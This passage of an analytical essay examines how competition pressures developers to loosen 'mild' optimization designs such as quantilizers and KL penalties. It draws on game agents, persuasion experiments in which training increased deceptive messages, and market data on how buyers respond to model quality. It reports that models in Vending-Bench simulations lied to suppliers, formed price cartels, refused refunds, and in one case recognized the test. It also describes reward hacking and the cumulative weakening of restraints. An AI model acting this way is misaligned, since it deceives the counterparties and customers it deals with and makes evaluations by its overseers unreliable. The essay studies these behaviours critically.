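An agent that needs people's help has to act in ways they expect. If two Diplomacy players want to attack together, one must order the attack and the other must order support for it, on the same turn and without discussion. Copies of one agent can learn to coordinate through any consistent set of signals, but people use only a few of the possible ones. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to language, since an agent that invented its own would almost certainly not arrive at English.

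More computing power does not solve this problem. DORA, which learned without human data, became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with six people. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

The two-player version is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. If such a game is balanced, it has a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. An agent can find this strategy by playing against itself, without any knowledge of human habits.

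An agent that stays near human play can therefore lose games in pure competition. The best move may be one that people almost never play, and the agent may also retain the human model's mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of making a losing mistake on each move, it will make at least one in about a third of 40-move games, and a strong opponent needs only one to win.

A KL penalty can still help an agent learn a competitive game. According to Jacob and colleagues, AlphaStar reached expert level in the video game StarCraft II after training with a KL penalty for diverging from human play. The penalty helped it explore and kept its strategies varied.

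### Drone volleyball

*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared several strengths of KL penalty in an experiment with simulated drones. Teams of three drones trained without human examples. They first learned separate skills, such as passing and attacking, and then a team strategy for combining them. In a final stage, they improved the skills and the strategy together by playing matches, with a KL penalty on each skill for moving away from a reference version.

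The researchers varied the penalty and measured how often the new team beat the team from the previous stage:

| Strength of penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Collapsed quickly |
| 0.0001 | Above 50% at some checkpoints |
| 0 | Slightly above zero |

An unchanged team would have won about half the time, so training without a penalty destroyed skills that the drones already had. Zhang and colleagues blame sparse rewards. Each drone adjusts its rotors 50 times a second but receives a reward only when a racket hits the ball or the rally ends. The KL penalty provides feedback at every step in between.

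The paper attributes the collapse under the strong penalty to small errors that build up when a drone rigidly copies its earlier behaviour. This explanation seems incomplete, because a perfect copy would also have won about half its matches.

Despite the restraint, the drones learned a new "dump" shot, in which the drone that normally sets up an attack sends the ball straight over the net. After the full final stage, the team beat its predecessor in 71.5% of matches.

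The result shows that a moderate penalty can improve training when rewards are rare. But the reference was the drones' own earlier skill, not behaviour that people had judged safe. A training method with more frequent rewards might have succeeded without the penalty.

### Messages tuned to win sales, votes and attention

Commercial tests usually compare different models, prompts or training methods, rather than a mild design with an unrestricted version of the same agent, so a difference in sales or profits can have many causes. They are mainly useful for showing what agents gain by competing harder, and how.

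In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played the audience, 20 simulated people with different biographies who chose between two messages at a time.

El and Zou used two training methods. In the simpler one, a model wrote two messages and learned to imitate the one most of the audience preferred. In the other, text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

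| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

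The models had instructions to stay truthful, but after training, one described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Campaign statements also became more populist, and more posts encouraged unsafe behaviour. Across all these harms and both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons.

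The gain in sales also appeared with real people, who said in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) that the pitch from Llama's text-feedback version would make them more likely to buy. They did not spend any money, so this is weaker evidence than actual purchases.

The paper's abstract makes the rise in deception that came with higher sales look larger than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 percentage points in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while the one with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points.

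Deception also seems too rare to explain most of the gains. GPT-4o flagged about 0.3 percentage points more of Llama's sales pitches. If each of those extra pitches won a comparison it would otherwise have had an even chance of winning, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation accounts for at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, a seller who discarded the flagged messages might keep most of the advantage, though El and Zou did not test this.

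The simpler training method already resembles a mild design. A model that imitated its winning messages perfectly would be a best-of-2 agent, which cannot make any message more than twice as likely as before. With this method, Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media more than doubled, from 1.7% to 4.0%. This suggests that a trained network can exceed the limit that perfect imitation would impose, though chance may have contributed because the rates are low.

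El and Zou's main experiments did not include a model with a KL limit. They cite a 2025 study by Kaczér and colleagues, who found that KL regularization reduced misalignment caused by narrow training but also lowered performance.

### Simulated businesses

Longer tests give an agent more ways to make money and to misbehave. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even reliable ones may go out of business. The agent is told that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance", so the score includes no penalty for dishonesty.

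Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, also runs an "arena" version in which several agents operate vending machines at the same location. The next table lists average balances from the solo version and conduct the company reported in either version. Most of the table's contents come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

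| Model | Average final balance, solo | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
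| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices when negotiating |

GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable model, was honest, so success on this test does not require dishonesty. But it may be more capable than the others, and it might have earned more by lying. Running the same model with and without a restriction on its conduct would be a better test of whether honesty reduces profit.

Comparing successive versions of one model family comes slightly closer to this. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped colluding, and it earned about $1,900 less than Claude Opus 5 in the solo test. That test has no rival sellers to collude with, so the end of collusion cannot explain the difference. Claude Opus 5's average is also uncertain by about $2,100 either way.

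Lower earnings can easily look like an effect of good behaviour when they have other causes. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. It earned much more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum, though still less than Opus 4.7. At maximum effort, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it lose useful information.

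The newest result is also ambiguous. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in November 2026, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a test of running a vending machine. The model haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Such caution costs money, but the model also recognized the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that its suppliers and customers were not real. Its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it would run an actual shop.

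### Bargaining

In one run of these simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 got a lower price after lying to a supplier. It was paying its existing supplier $1.35 per soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. An agent limited to truthful statements could still have asked the competitor for $1.00, but Andon Labs did not test whether the competitor would have agreed.

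Agents in the arena also bargain with each other, usually over prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in one contest, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. In other simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to control a competitor's prices by making that competitor dependent on it for supplies.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also broke 11 price truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. Such tactics may raise profits within a simulated year, but a real business that used them would risk lawsuits and lose the trust of its partners.

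None of these models had a known limit on how hard it could optimize, so the results do not show how a quantilizer or a satisficer would bargain. The auction experiment by Farquhar and colleagues came closer because it compared bidders trained with and without MONA, but its result was inconclusive.

A satisficer is especially vulnerable in bargaining because an opponent can learn its threshold. A buyer who knows that Simon's house seller will accept $15,000 will offer only that, even if the buyer values the house at $18,000. In a solo task, a satisficer might do much better than its threshold by luck, but a well-informed opponent can hold it to the minimum every time. Hiding the threshold would help, and so would raising it when several buyers are interested.

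## Whether a performance gap decides who wins customers

A customer who takes the better of two offers will do so even if the difference is small. A vendor with slightly lower average quality can therefore lose most comparisons, though it can also lose very few if buyers judge quality badly or care more about price. In data from 2025 and 2026, buyers of AI models responded strongly to quality, although most usage went to models well below the best.

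### From average scores to contests won

Suppose one vendor runs a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 and its rival runs best-of-100. Both use the same base policy and the same score, which measures exactly what the buyer wants. If scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer gains 1.75σ on average and the rival 2.51σ. The quantilizer delivers 70% of the rival's gain but wins only about 10% of direct comparisons.

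Ranks make this easy to derive. Let *u* be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below the quantilizer's output. Because the quantilizer picks from the top fraction *q*, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 − *q* and 1. Each of the rival's *n* draws scores lower with probability *u*, so all of them do with probability *u*ⁿ. Averaging *u*ⁿ over the quantilizer's possible ranks gives

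chance that the quantilizer wins = [1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n*+1)] / (*q*(*n* + 1))

With *q* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, this is almost exactly 1/10.1, or 9.9%. About ten of the rival's hundred draws land in the top tenth, and the quantilizer's single draw from that tenth has to beat all of them.

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 wins about 63% of comparisons against the same rival. The two designs are evenly matched when *q* is about 0.016.

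The formula does not depend on σ or any other feature of the score distribution. Under the Pareto distribution used earlier, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 delivers only 27% of the rival's gain but wins 10% of comparisons. A win rate is therefore a poor measure of how much value a customer loses by choosing the weaker agent.

The weaker vendor wins more often when buyers judge offers inaccurately. If a buyer misjudges each offer by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1σ, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 wins about 31% of comparisons. The rival's average lead is still 0.75σ, but the perceived difference between two offers now has a standard deviation of about 1.5σ, mostly because of the buyer's errors.

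This protection weakens when buyers test more. A buyer who tries both agents on ten tasks and compares the averages would choose the quantilizer only about 6% of the time. Public benchmarks average over hundreds or thousands of tasks, so they can reveal a gap that no single customer would notice in daily use.

### Two economic arguments

Economists have given reasons both for thinking that small shortfalls hardly matter and for thinking that they matter enormously.

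George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985) that a firm whose choice is close to the best one loses very little profit. If profit rises smoothly to a peak and then falls, it is almost flat near the peak, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it. Such a firm has little reason to change, and competitors have little advantage over it. Akerlof and Yellen were mainly interested in showing that these small errors can add up to large effects on the whole economy.

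Mild optimizers can be in this position when the score they optimize is flawed. On the best-of-*n* curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, an agent that covers 90% of the distance to the point where true reward peaks gets 99% of the peak gain.

If the score is accurate, the true reward has no such peak, because harder optimization always increases it. With normally distributed scores, the gain grows with the square root of the KL budget, so cutting the budget by 10% loses about 5% of the gain and halving it loses 29%. Akerlof and Yellen's argument therefore applies most strongly to mild designs on the tasks where they are most needed, provided that customers respond to the true reward.

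Sherwin Rosen reached a very different conclusion about markets for talent in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Top performers earn far more than second-rank ones, even though "most consumers would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between them, as he writes in a passage quoted in a Minneapolis Fed article. The Fed article also mentions a year in which U2's members shared $69 million and Aerosmith's shared $25 million.

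Rosen gave two reasons: several mediocre performances are a poor substitute for one outstanding one, and recording and broadcasting let one performer serve a huge audience. Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and Superstars* that Rosen's model does not need the first reason, because selling more is enough to make the better performers' total earnings rise so steeply. Software fits this account well, since a company can run copies of its best model for as many customers as it has the computing power to serve.

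Which argument applies depends on the market.

| Feature of the market | A small gap matters less if | A small gap matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers need | Work that meets a fixed standard | The best result available |
| How they compare vendors | A few trials with noisy results | Many trials or reliable rankings |
| The leading vendor's capacity | It is limited or expensive | It can serve everyone cheaply |
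| Differences between products | Each suits different tasks | They are interchangeable |
| Cost of switching | High | Low |

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes a market with the milder form of the first feature. Each buyer has a minimum acceptable quality and pays only for a model that reaches it. A mild design that meets the minimum keeps that buyer unless a rival offers something else the buyer wants, such as a lower price. As models improve, a restrained model may also come to meet standards that only the best unrestrained models could meet a year earlier.

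Switching costs protect whichever design a customer already uses. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that these costs could rise as companies connect AI agents more deeply to their computer systems. Higher switching costs would help a mild design that already has customers, but would make it harder for a new one to win customers from an unrestrained incumbent.

### How buyers respond to quality

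The most detailed estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every major AI company. Developers can switch models there by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) combines OpenRouter's weekly usage figures with prices and benchmark results. It estimates that raising a model's capability by one standard deviation, measured across the models on sale, multiplies its share of usage by about 15.

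The response varies greatly by task. The next table uses their estimates to compare two models that differ only in capability. It shows the weaker model's share as a percentage of the stronger model's share.

| Capability gap, in standard deviations | Programming | Translation | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 63% | 87% |
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 58% |

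A mild design that was 0.1 standard deviations less capable than its rival would get about three quarters as much programming business as the rival and nearly as much trivia business. If every buyer chose the best model, it would get none. Nobody has measured the loss from a mild design in these units. The average capability of the models that programmers use grew by about one standard deviation a year, so a gap of 0.1 is about five weeks of progress.

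The table uses estimates for April 2024 to May 2025, when the records covered every model. Estimates that include later weeks are lower for every task, partly because the later records list only the 50 largest models in each category. The trivia estimate is so uncertain that capability may not matter at all for that task.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to move more slowly. Even OpenRouter's customers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their adjustment to a new model, because they have to test it on their own work and adapt their software.

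Being slightly behind still costs a company revenue within months. The typical leading model loses half its share of revenue in 12 weeks and 96% in a year, although neither the model nor its price has changed much. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses. In programming the share halves in nine weeks, while in translation it does not fall during the first year.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that customers were more loyal to their supplier over shorter periods. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as usage of the new model rose, and usage of other companies' models hardly changed. Their comparison covers only about 20 days on either side of each release. The two findings are compatible if customers first try their current supplier's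 next model and move to rivals over the following months. In that case, a developer that adopted a milder design might have one or two releases to close a performance gap.

### Why weaker models still sell

Buyers care about more than quality. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, at least 90% of OpenRouter usage went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on a combined index of benchmarks, although the best model scored above 0.7. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. No single model led in every kind of task.

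Small models keep customers largely because they are cheap, so their success doesn't show that customers would accept lower quality at the same price. This is a reason for caution about mild designs. A model trained with a KL penalty costs about as much to run as the same model trained without one, and a quantilizer that generates 1,000 drafts for each answer costs far more to run than a model that generates one.

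A vendor could offer a discount to make up for lower quality. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a model that is 0.1 standard deviations less capable would have to be about a third cheaper to keep the same share. The discount needed may be smaller, because their price estimate compares different models, and expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks don't measure. Those advantages would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

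Buyers also seem to avoid models that use many tokens. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, had about a seventh of the share of other models with the same measured capability, price per token and other recorded features. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the cost of the extra tokens. Designs that generate many drafts, including quantilizers and best-of-*n*, could face the same resistance.

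Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a pricing model in which customers who gain little from AI choose cheap open-source models and those who gain a lot stay with premium ones. If that is right, a mild design that is both expensive and slightly weaker would appeal to neither group unless customers valued its restraint.

Customers who use several models might keep a mild design for some of their work. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter commonly use more than one model. Data from Microsoft's cloud service are less encouraging for second-best models. The share of firms using several models in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave more than 90% of their usage to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms experimenting with other models.

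### A yardstick for the size of a gap

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic nevertheless recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge tasks.

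A leading AI company therefore advises most customers to use a model that completes about half as many of these projects. Cost may be part of the reason. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

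The recommendation is weaker evidence than sales would be. Anthropic sells both models, so it keeps a customer who chooses the weaker one. A company whose only model scored 21% might fare much worse against a rival whose model scored 41%.

Most measured losses from light restraints are far smaller than this gap. In Han and colleagues' training runs, the KL penalty lowered average accuracy on mathematics by 0.6 percentage points. Stricter designs can lose at least as much as Opus 5.5 does. In theory, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gets 36% of the gain of a maximizer with a million options, if scores are accurate and normally distributed.

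These percentages are on different scales, and scores on the Remote Labor Index depend heavily on the threshold for passing. Suppose the quality of each model's work follows a normal distribution across projects, with the same spread for both models. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% and Opus 5.5's score of 21% then correspond to a quality gap of about 0.59 standard deviations. If the threshold were low enough for Fable 5.2 to pass 97% of the time, the same quality gap would put Opus 5.5 at about 90%, and the difference between their scores would shrink from 20 points to seven.

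The gap of 0.59 and the 0.75σ gap between the 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-100 are in different units. In the quantilizer comparison, σ measures how much the base policy's outputs vary on one task, while the index's standard deviation also reflects how much harder some projects are than others.

Small losses in reliability matter more on longer tasks. If a project has 50 steps and fails when any step fails, a 41.3% success rate requires 98.2% reliability at each step, and a 21% success rate requires 96.9%. A restraint that lowered Fable 5.2's reliability by half a percentage point per step would reduce its score from 41.3% to about 32%. The small losses on short mathematics problems could therefore become commercially important for agents that work for hours, though no experiment has tested this.

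Benchmarks are more reliable for showing that one design beats another than for showing by how much, because two sound scales can agree on the order of models but disagree on the size of the gaps between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) removed six benchmarks or models used to anchor a capability scale, because models might have seen the answers in training. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two ways of treating measurement error, the estimated annual rate of decline in quality-adjusted prices dropped by 0.40 to 0.51 in logarithms, compared with a main estimate of 0.51.

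### Loosening the restraint a little at a time

A company under pressure can lower *q* or β slightly instead of abandoning a mild design, and still advertise a quantilizer or a KL-regularized agent.

Two competing quantilizers show how strong this temptation is. Suppose two vendors use the same base policy and score, but one sets *q* to half the other's value. Half of the time, the output of the vendor with the higher *q* falls within the stricter selection, and each vendor is then equally likely to score higher. Otherwise, the vendor with the lower *q* always scores higher, so it wins 75% of comparisons overall, whatever the distribution of scores.

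| *q* | Average gain, normal scores | Wins against the previous setting | Most that any action's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75σ | | 10 times |
| 0.05 | 2.06σ | 75% | 20 times |
| 0.025 | 2.34σ | 75% | 40 times |
| 0.0125 | 2.59σ | 75% | 80 times |

Each halving improves the product by less than the one before, but it wins just as many comparisons and doubles the largest possible hidden harm. After ten halvings, the average gain would be about 4σ, a little more than twice its starting value, and the cap on hidden harm would have risen from 10 to 10,240.

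*Embedded Agency* calls the quantilizer's risk level "a knob to turn", and competition gives developers another reason to raise it by lowering *q*. In the marketing example, a buyer sees the extra sign-ups from a lower *q* immediately, but sees the refunds and complaints later or never.

A less obvious way to loosen a KL-regularized agent is to periodically replace the reference model with the latest version, as several of the training recipes described earlier do. The agent can then move far from its original behaviour while β stays the same. The tiny or absent penalties in published recipes for mathematics and programming also show that β has no natural minimum, although developers chose them for technical reasons, not because customers forced them to.

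A restraint can also disappear from one generation of a system to the next. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Its designers would have to build the restraint into each successor, and each time they would face the same pressure to choose a looser setting.

Some vendors would stop loosening the constraint on their own, because they can measure the true reward and would see their product get worse if they optimized a flawed score past the point where true reward peaks. Vendors that cannot measure the true reward, or whose customers cannot, have no such signal.

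### When customers notice the true reward

The mild design can win customers who notice only some of the hidden costs. Suppose a buyer notices a fraction *v* of each marketing plan's hidden costs. The maximizer's plan J appears to be worth 12 − 22*v*, and a plan from the quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 appears to be worth 8.15 − 2.2*v* on average. The two are equal when *v* is about 0.19, and above that the quantilizer looks better.

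The share of comparisons the quantilizer wins changes even more abruptly. A buyer who notices 15% of the hidden harm never prefers the quantilizer's plan, one who notices 20% prefers it 70% of the time, and one who notices 25% prefers it 95% of the time. The figures depend on how harmful plan J is, but a similar jump would occur whenever the most aggressive option does a lot of hidden harm.

Indirect evidence suggests that buyers of AI models consider more than benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark results. Even so, open-source models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Customers may have found the closed models better in ways that the benchmarks do not measure. They may also have been paying for a familiar brand, privacy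 or customer support, so the finding does not show that they can detect reward hacking.

How quickly customers discover a problem depends on the product. If a database's features do not work together, a company that installs it is likely to find out soon after trying to combine them. False claims in an advertisement may take months to produce refunds and complaints. A typical leading model loses three quarters of its revenue share within about 20 weeks of its launch period, so a problem that takes six months to appear may do little damage to the revenue of the model that caused it.

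The developer could still lose customers if they remember the problem when deciding whether to buy its next model. A good reputation would then benefit companies that expect to sell many generations of models, but concern for reputation would do less to restrain a company that needs to win customers this quarter to survive.

Customers will not correct a harm that falls on someone else. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a bank would have no commercial reason to prefer the restrained agent even if it knew the other agent discriminated by nationality, unless rejected applicants, regulators or courts made the discrimination expensive.
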